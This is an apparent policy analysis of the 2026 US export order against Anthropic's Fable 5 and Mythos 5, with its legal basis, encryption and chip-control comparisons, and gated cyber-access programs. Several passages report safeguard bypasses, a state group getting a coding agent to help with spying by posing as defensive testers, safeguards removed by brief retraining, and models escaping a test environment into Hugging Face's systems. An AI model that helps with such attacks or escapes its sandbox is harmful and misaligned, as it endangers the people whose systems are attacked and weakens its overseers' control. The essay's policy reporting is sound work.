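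Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around some of those safeguards, and their report reached the government. Officials spent hours on the morning of Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, but did not explain the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

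Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to export either model to any country or to release it to any foreign national, including those on its own staff. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. The order still allowed American citizens and permanent residents to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

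Asking each user for a passport would have solved only part of the problem. Many people reach a model through another company's software, which may send their requests to Anthropic automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that a foreign employee or contractor using the models indirectly could also cause a deemed export. Anthropic would have needed to know the nationalities of its customers and their employees.

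The order also hindered work on the models' safety. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) warned that a ban on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. By June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked the government to lift the restrictions.

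| | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricted | Weights of closed models above a training threshold | Two named models, including use over the internet |
| Whom it bound | All exporters | Anthropic |
| Foreign staff of American companies | Permanent employees exempt | No access without a license |
| How it began | Public rule, with four months to comply | Private letter, effective at once |
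| What happened to it | Commerce did not enforce it | Commerce withdrew it after 18 days |

### How serious was the security problem?

The two sides disagreed about what the Amazon researchers had found and about how Anthropic had responded.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, gave the administration's account in a post on X. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), he said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the government reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. He also said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accused the company of not taking the request seriously enough. Fox Business also reported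 that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

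Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. The Amazon report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, which all eight models Anthropic tried could reproduce. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Anthropic's results are right, blocking Fable 5 did not deny foreign intelligence agencies that ability, since they could get it from a Chinese model.

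Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had a strong interest in getting its product back, but the government published no evidence against its findings. The comparison also doesn't fully address the government's concern, because it covers only one technique and the next might have worked better. Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It argued that it could make such a bypass difficult to find and detect misuse quickly, and that no developer could promise more. It also said that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything.

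A weakness in Fable 5's filters also does not explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to vetted organizations. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a possible reason, that officials were worried about Chinese access to Mythos, but it could not establish which organization had gained access or how. One fear was distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers.

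Kessler denied in July that a complaint from Amazon had been enough to trigger the order. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told a House committee, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had evaluated the risks itself and pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers examined the company's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency, although the researchers could have considered the safeguards very strong but still inadequate.

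### How Commerce lifted the restrictions

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. On June 26, Lutnick let the company restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time." The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, so for a few days the government allowed the version with fewer safeguards and blocked the one with more, because the two differed in who could use them.

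Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them without waiting to be asked
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

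Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

In its own, more detailed announcement, Anthropic promised designated agencies early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so they could test the models and the safeguards before release. It would also provide staff and computing power for government research, and give officials its reports on misuse before publishing them. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company was preparing to go public, which gave it a further reason to avoid a long fight with the administration.

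The company also trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter blocked a larger number of harmless requests too, including routine programming and debugging.

None of these published terms dealt with nationality. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to customers worldwide without solving the problem that had forced it to shut the model off for everyone. The government had used a law about foreigners to get a technical fix and a closer role in the company's future releases.

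### Is a prompt and a reply an export?

Bloomberg published the June 12 letter four days after Lutnick sent it. In it, he cited two legal provisions, and lawyers quickly found problems with both.

One was section 744.22 of BIS's regulations, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for finding such a risk. But the firm knew of no precedent for using a provision about particular countries to restrict every foreigner worldwide. Just Security points out that "is informed" letters usually concern named customers. Commerce could reply that a narrower ban would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in Canada under a false name. Harvard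 Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

The other provision was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had first completed the interagency review and public notice that the section requires. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether officials had tested other companies' models by the same standard. Kessler said in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not need one. That may be true of letters under BIS's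 regulations, but it does not show that Commerce could skip the steps Congress required for controls on emerging technologies.

Commerce also had to show that the models were something it could control. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not name any item for which the two models were necessary. The regulations list "models" as an example of technology, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and did not refer to AI.

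#### Sending and releasing

Even if the models count as controlled technology, Anthropic needed a license only if it was exporting them. A customer in Paris who asks Fable 5 to check a contract receives text, but no weights, source code or other part of the model.

Lutnick's order covered sending or taking a model out of the United States and releasing it to a foreign national. The Paris customer's exchange does not send the model anywhere. When BIS wrote to Anthropic, the agency's website still carried its older advice that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

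The remaining possibility was a release, which is also the basis of the deemed export rule for foreigners inside the United States. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly does not necessarily release its technology to the viewer. Potential access is not a release either, because it does not reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a conversation with Fable 5 as a release of the model.

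The Commerce Department's best reply is that, through distillation, a large number of answers may gradually reveal what the model has learned. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of distilling its models.

Harvard Law Review responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. The deemed export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can work backwards from it to approximate the source code. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer should not count as a release just because someone could use it for distillation. The comparison is limited because the exemption for object code applies only inside the United States, and sending a controlled program abroad is still an export. Anthropic also says its rivals are already using distillation. But distillation takes a very large number of questions, so it would better justify action against suspicious bulk users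 than a ban on all foreigners, including those who only want a contract checked.

#### Could the answers be the export?

Rozenshtein considered a different theory, that the controlled technology is the model's answers. Instructions for a cyberattack might be information necessary to develop or use a controlled hacking tool, and a model plainly releases an answer to the person who reads it. This theory would avoid most of the problems with cloud services.

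But it fits the June order poorly. Lutnick named the two models and did not identify any forbidden answers. Most of what Fable 5 wrote for foreign customers had nothing to do with hacking. Rozenshtein argues that to justify a total ban, Commerce would have to show that the filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters were that weak.

#### The exception for published software

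The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might also have escaped the order through section 734.7 of the regulations, which exempts widely disseminated software. At first sight the exemption does not fit, because Anthropic had let the public use Fable 5 without giving anyone a copy.

Commerce's own theory strengthens the argument. If letting someone use a model transfers it to that person, Anthropic had already transferred Fable 5 to the general public before the letter arrived. If use does not transfer the model, there was no export to license. The argument would not apply to Mythos 5, which was never open to the public.

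#### Other powers the government might use

Commerce could instead have put the models on its public control list. Harvard Law Review thought this unlikely on the grounds that BIS had rescinded the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, but BIS had only announced that it would. Even so, the existing list entry covered model weights and would not have reached customers who never received them. Mayer Brown suggests using a temporary list category, 0Y521, in which BIS could set out technical criteria for all developers.

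The Treasury Department's sanctions powers are broader in some ways and already cover certain cloud services for Russia. But the sanctions law protects "informational materials," a term that might include a model's answers. The law also has no close equivalent to a private letter that imposes a license requirement on one company.

The *Remote Access Security Act*, which the House passed in January 2026, would help Commerce more than any of these. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The Commerce secretary would also have to find that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. This seems to cover a foreign student in Boston who uses a server in Virginia as well as the customer in Paris. Commerce would no longer have to argue that a reply releases the model, but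 it would still have to show that the model was a controlled item.

Supporters have mostly promoted the bill as a way to keep Chinese companies from renting chips they cannot buy. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) made the same case on June 25, two weeks after the order to Anthropic. But the bill applies to any controlled item. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned rules on remote access, but would not need their approval.

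Rozenshtein found the legal basis for the June order plausible on its face, while Harvard Law Review called it novel and uncertain. They disagree less than this suggests, because Rozenshtein wrote before the letter was public and also doubted that remote use was an export. Based on the published text, Commerce had a reasonable claim to control the weights but a weak claim to control ordinary conversations with the model.

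### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the federal government in Washington, D.C., on June 23, asking a judge to cancel the order. Legion, a company in San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, and it relied on Anthropic's models.

Legion was an American company, but some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada. They would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality, so Legion could blame the order itself and not just how Anthropic complied. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could not regain ground lost to competitors while AI was advancing so fast.

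Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also claimed that the models and their answers were informational materials, which would strengthen a free-speech objection too.

Access returned a week after Legion sued, and the company dropped the case. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of its lawyers complained that a federal agency could still shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process." As in Bernstein's case over encryption code, the government changed its position before a higher court could settle the question, but in Legion's case not even a trial judge had ruled on it.

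### Restrictions without a formal order

The government influenced the next major release without sending a second letter. On June 26, OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal." OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

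At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward if it did not volunteer. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models." The executive order was still voluntary, but a company that ignored it risked receiving a letter like Anthropic's. This gives officials influence even if the legal theory behind the letter is wrong, because few companies could tolerate having a major product offline while they waited for a court to reject it.

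Kessler expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models. According to Morrison Foerster, the BIS rule of November 2026 applies to advanced chips in data centers, so it did not settle whether using a finished model is an export.

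## How far does the comparison between encryption and frontier AI hold?

The comparison holds best for open-weight models, which people can copy and run without the developer's help, as they did with PGP. It fits hosted models much less well, because the developer keeps the weights and can watch or stop what customers do. Both kinds of model depend on scarce, expensive chips, which give governments a means of control they never had over encryption.

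| Feature | Encryption software in the 1990s | Open-weight frontier model | Hosted frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | High, unless someone steals the weights |
| Cost of building | A skilled programmer's time | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Scarce hardware | None | Needed for training, and to run the largest models | Needed for training and running |
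| What the user receives | The whole program | The weights | Answers |
| Attack or defense | Almost entirely defense | Both, and users can remove the safeguards | Both, but the developer can block requests and close accounts |
| Worst plausible harm | Lost intelligence and evidence | Direct help with major cyberattacks or weapons | The same, if the safeguards fail |
| Speed of imitation | Little delay, since the methods were public | Immediate, by copying | Probably months, by training a rival model |

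### Copying a model and running it

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill about 2.8 terabytes, which a one-gigabit internet connection can transfer in a little over six hours. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) see the same problem as in the 1990s, that export controls work poorly on software that people can copy at almost no cost. Gomes (2026) writes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that open weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges."

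Running the copy is harder. PGP worked on a home computer, but a model of that size needs more than a hundred times the memory of a typical laptop, so most people who want to run it must rent or buy a powerful server. This requirement limits access only to the largest models, and only for a short time. Gomes notes that people already run smaller, compressed models on consumer hardware. The cost of getting answers as good as those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

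Building a frontier model is much harder than writing encryption software. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a single training program in 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, and report that the cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. In the 1990s, stopping one exporter of encryption achieved little because programmers in many countries could write a substitute. Few organizations can train a frontier model, so a government could regulate them one by one. But if an organization it can't regulate publishes its model's weights, everyone else can use the model without paying to train it.

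### How quickly can rivals catch up?

A control on hosted models achieves little if people can download something just as good. Woodward and Rogoyski summarize a test of Kimi K3's hacking abilities that the British AI Security Institute and the American agency CAISI published on July 23, 2026. One part used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs code from websites in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious result a model could achieve was to run code of its choice on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, whereas the most capable closed models did it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

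Another part simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

American companies therefore had a lead in July 2026, but a foreign attacker would have found the gap smaller than the difference in scores. The testers had measured the American models' full ability by switching off their safeguards, which stay on for ordinary customers. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

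Rivals can also catch up through distillation, which means training their own model on a hosted model's answers. The answers reveal some of what the hosted model has learned, and rivals can use them without obtaining the weights. Encryption had no close equivalent. A bank customer with a 128-bit browser learned nothing from using it that would help a rival build one, and rivals could look up the cipher anyway.

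Distillation makes a hosted model harder to keep exclusive than the table's row on copying implies, but it is slower than downloading a file. A rival needs chips to train its own model, which may acquire only some of the original's abilities. The rival also has to query the original through accounts that the developer can monitor and close, a control the developer loses once it publishes the weights.

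### Attack, defense and the worst case

Strong encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, though it can also help criminals hide evidence. Unlike encryption, AI can break into computers and find the flaws that let attackers in.

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to try to spy on about thirty organizations. The operators got the model to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive testing, and the model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and the operators had to check the model's findings because it fabricated some of them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models had progressed over eighteen months from completing almost none of a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half. A full attempt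 cost about £65.

Defenders have benefited too. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in July 2025. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and programmers were able to fix it before anyone exploited it. Restricting such a tool could weaken defenders as well as attackers. The encryption rules also weakened defenders, but the technology they kept from criminals and spies was mostly useful for hiding rather than attacking.

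The developer of a hosted model can respond when someone misuses it. Anthropic could discover the spying campaign because the group was using its service, and after the June 2026 order it could retrain Fable 5's filter for every user at once. Nobody can monitor or update every copy of an open-weight model in this way. According to Gomes, the AI Security Institute found that people could remove a model's safeguards in minutes by training it on a few dozen examples. Hosted models are also vulnerable if customers can retrain them. Researchers compromised GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by retraining it on ten examples for less than 20 cents, but OpenAI could still withdraw the retraining service.

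The worst plausible harm from frontier AI is greater than it was from encryption. In 2022, a ransomware attack led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency, and AI could make such attacks more common by reducing the need for skilled hackers. But Woodward and Rogoyski also note that the AI-assisted campaigns observed so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Their evidence supports serious concern about cyberattacks but does not show how likely a catastrophe is.

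How useful a control is when some people can evade it also depends on the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. The NSA could benefit from export rules that determined people evaded, because it wanted to search large volumes of ordinary traffic and most ordinary users kept weak encryption. With AI, the main fear is of a few capable attackers, who are the people most likely to get around a restriction, so keeping everyone else away from the model does little to stop them. A restriction that only delays attackers can still help if defenders use the time to fix their systems.

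### Why does a compute threshold weaken with age?

The Diffusion Rule's threshold was 10^26 training operations, while the European Union presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations could pose systemic risks.

These thresholds become outdated because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They put the results of 179 models on 38 tests onto a single scale of capability, *C*, and related it to training computation, *F*, with the equation

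*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with more computation, and *b* is the quality of the training methods. To estimate *k*, the team compared larger and smaller models within three families of Meta's Llama models, because each family used the same methods throughout. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives about 1.77, and *e* to that power is roughly 6, so the computation needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

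At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year. Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would offset only about fifteen months of progress.

| Improvement in efficiency per year | Operations needed after one year | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
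| Fiftyfold | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

The sixfold figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold one, depending on which Llama family they used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of twofold to sixfold. A rival must also know the better methods to benefit from them, and companies keep some secret.

This problem already affects Anthropic's models. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That count includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied there that, given the wording, Mythos and Fable could have used more. The old threshold might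 therefore have covered the two models in the June order but missed other powerful ones.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying only on a threshold of 10^26 training operations had left an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation, according to the Chinese-language article *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed in July that some of its models got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. In a policy proposal that June, Anthropic (2026) recommended covering large developers' models from 10^25 operations. It added that regulators might eventually need a threshold based on what models can do, since the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

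A fixed limit on key length became stricter as computers got faster, because a 40-bit product gave its user less and less protection. A fixed compute threshold becomes looser over time, because it lets through increasingly capable models. A government that leaves the threshold unchanged therefore relaxes its control without deciding to. Key length was also the better measure, since training compute gives only a rough idea of what a model can do.

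Distillation makes the measure even less reliable. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate because such models also benefit from computation done outside their own training run. A distilled model could stay below a threshold even though much of its ability came from a model above it.

### Chips and the November 2026 rule

AI is easier to control than encryption because it depends on chips, which can't be e-mailed the way software can. According to figures cited by Gomes, the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China has about 15 percent. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

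Chinese companies could make up for some of this by renting American chips abroad. BIS announced in November 2026 that its new rule on remote access would stop them from using foreign data centers to get around the shipment restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster, chip suppliers need a license if they know that a data center will provide these companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation.

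For the 16-bit operations common in AI training, the threshold equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. At full speed, that much capacity would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations and more than four years to perform 10^26, and real training runs are slower. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough capacity to run many models or train modest ones without its supplier needing a license, but not enough to train one of the largest models in a reasonable time. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, this threshold will also become less effective.

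BIS also anticipated some ways around the rule. The rule adds together the capacity of data centers linked to work as a unit, and it covers chips that an owner repurposes after delivery. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Because of the risk of diversion, BIS now also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for customers headquartered in the United States.

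The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. So the government dropped the AI control most similar to the old encryption rules while tightening the control on chips.

It is too early to tell how much the rule will slow Chinese companies, and smugglers have evaded chip controls before. The US Justice Department broke up a network that had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million in Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. A large cluster is still much harder to hide than a copy of PGP, because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.

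Chip controls may preserve a lead without keeping any particular ability from a rival. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so companies with plenty of chips can keep moving ahead. Meanwhile, a rival needs fewer chips each year to reproduce what the leaders could do the year before. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors will therefore have to monitor more and more computing power to detect the training of a model with a given capability. A lasting lead may be enough for officials who want to stay ahead of China's military, but it does not help if they fear that anyone at all will acquire a certain dangerous ability.

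### Did CoCom work?

CoCom, the Western allies' Cold War export control group, is the main precedent for controlling hardware. Galeev and Sastry conclude in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that "for all intents and purposes, it worked," but their evidence is more mixed. CoCom had no binding treaty, and only the United States controlled what happened to goods after the first sale. The Soviet Union smuggled in computers that helped it design missiles and aircraft.

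In the most notorious case, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg supplied restricted equipment for computer-controlled machine tools to the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. Norway's trade ministry listed the equipment as spare parts for a civilian facility, and Japan's trade ministry recorded it as older models that were not on CoCom's list. The equipment made Soviet submarines quieter and harder to detect. The United States responded by sanctioning Kongsberg and banning imports of Toshiba products.

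Galeev and Sastry argue that the Soviet Union often wasted what it obtained. A truck factory, a military plant, the state tourism agency and the Olympic committee might all try to get the same IBM computer. CoCom's record therefore depended partly on Soviet disorganization as well as on the controls. The article does not estimate how far Soviet computing would have advanced without CoCom, so the view that CoCom worked remains a judgment.

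China is a more difficult target. It sells technology around the world, recruits foreign specialists and can retaliate by withholding rare earth minerals, which chipmakers need. CoCom also had the support of most leading industrial countries, whereas the United States now has to build a coalition while the race is under way. Galeev and Sastry recommend working with allies and tracking chips after sale. The history they describe supports hardware controls that many countries enforce, but it offers little support for a sudden order by one country against a hosted model.

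### Do controls backfire?

Export controls probably kept strong encryption out of ordinary browsers for about five years. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the controls failed, and Gomes agrees, blaming the ease of copying code. That judgment is too simple, but both papers are right that the controls could not keep the knowledge from spreading or stop determined users. That lesson applies to published model weights, but not to chips or to a service that a company can switch off.

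For hosted models, Woodward and Rogoyski suggest a better precedent, the GPS navigation system. Until 2000, the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Foreigners depended on a service they could not copy, as they do with a hosted model, so Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou. But navigation satellites also have military uses, and these governments might have wanted their own systems even if they had trusted Washington completely.

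Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) think, in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, that the same thing is already happening with AI. The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and promoted it as free of borders. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, Chinese open-weight models' share of use rose from less than 2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent among the top models in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that three years of chip controls pushed China to develop cheaper models and give them away, and that the gap with the United States narrowed.

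Graylin and Rosenwasser have better evidence of lost trust than of lost technical advantage. A model like GLM-5.2 takes more than a day to train, so the June order can have affected only its timing and marketing. OpenRouter's customers shop around, and many may simply prefer a lower price. The technical gap might also have narrowed faster without the chip controls, and a substantial gap in hacking ability remained in the Kimi K3 test. But Graylin and Rosenwasser's argument about hosted models is strong, because customers who have lost a service overnight have good reason to arrange a substitute.

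William Reinsch, who ran the Commerce Department's dual-use controls in the 1990s, thinks supporters and opponents of strict export controls both underestimate the harm their policies can do. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he writes that weak controls let dangerous technology reach hostile states, while strict controls deprive American companies of the revenue they need for their next products and encourage foreigners to develop alternatives. He says strict controls have had this effect on encryption, night vision equipment, communications satellites and semiconductors. He also doubts that a technical fix can resolve the dilemma, because no safeguard is permanent.

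Reinsch says leaks matter more now that the United States has a capable competitor close behind it. That favors stricter controls than he would have wanted in the 1990s, but he offers no rule for deciding how strict they should be. He would prefer that the United States keep innovating faster than its rivals. This could keep the country ahead of China, but it would not stop a criminal from misusing an American model, and rivals that distill American models would have better answers to train on.

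## Who gains power when access to frontier AI is restricted?

If anyone can use a powerful AI model, the main danger is that a few of its many users will want to do harm. Gating, which means limiting who can use a model or which of its abilities they can use, reduces that danger. But it gives more power to the people who still have the full model and to those who decide who else can have it.

Suppose, to illustrate the tradeoff, that one person in a million would use a certain model for a serious attack. If 10 million people have access, the developer should expect about ten attackers. If it admits only 10,000 people, and they are no more trustworthy than the public, there is about a 1 percent chance that any of them is an attacker. Vetting should reduce the risk further.

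Restricting access to frontier AI gives the few people who still have it, including the developer's own staff and officials who can demand access, an advantage they would not have if everyone had the same tool. Someone who can find the flaws in any company's software is more dangerous when the company cannot find those flaws first. Power becomes concentrated when a few firms, officials or states hold a decisive ability that others lack and cannot check.

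### How does gating work in late 2026?

AI companies mainly restrict access to hacking abilities, because attackers and defenders need the same skills. To learn whether a flaw is serious, a security team may have to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in.

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in early April 2026 by giving about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5. The organizations included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The June expansion added organizations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and health care providers. Anthropic chose organizations because a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most of them, it estimated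 that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic decided who got access to Mythos Preview first, and its order was not always the one a government might have chosen. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA, the US government's own cyber defense agency, got full access only in about the second week of June. The agency still had no clear guidance from the White House, so Anthropic may not have caused the delay.

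On October 6, Anthropic opened a much wider program with three tiers, and it is moving Glasswing members into the top tier. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's public models block most security work, and the program removes some of those blocks for professionals. OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak, has two tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply |
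|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analyzing malicious software, checking flaws | Organizations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks and writing exploits | Organizations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defensive work with general-purpose models | Organizations and individuals |
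| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorized test attacks and research with specialized models | Organizations and individuals |

Anthropic's lowest tier is fairly easy to enter. Under its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an individual with a paid account applies by showing a photo ID and describing their security work, and the company aims to decide within two days. A researcher working alone can therefore apply to use a successor to the model that only about 50 organizations had in April, though Anthropic still blocks most help with attacks.

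The middle tier requires much more evidence. A large company has to prove that it has a serious security program and that someone with authority approves each test. A small testing firm without industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, at least two certified testers, public information about its services and proof of recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier.

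An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), also from October, lists reasons the company might reject an organization. Anthropic may be unable to confirm the applicant's identity, or it may fear that a government could force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An applicant's location clearly matters, although the criteria don't name any countries.

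When OpenAI decides who gets access to its specialized models, it considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem." The last criterion leaves a lot to the company's judgment. Buying a contract does not guarantee access.

OpenAI's two access tiers, Blue and Red, differ greatly in what the models will do. The company's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test with requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, fulfilled 1.5 percent of the requests with its usual safeguards and 2 percent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was available only through Red, fulfilled 95 percent.

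The newest models still go to a few customers first. On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of Red customers and said it would admit the others over the following weeks. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that Google also gives vetted defenders a version of Gemini 4 Argon without the usual limits on hacking.

### Does gating give defenders a useful head start?

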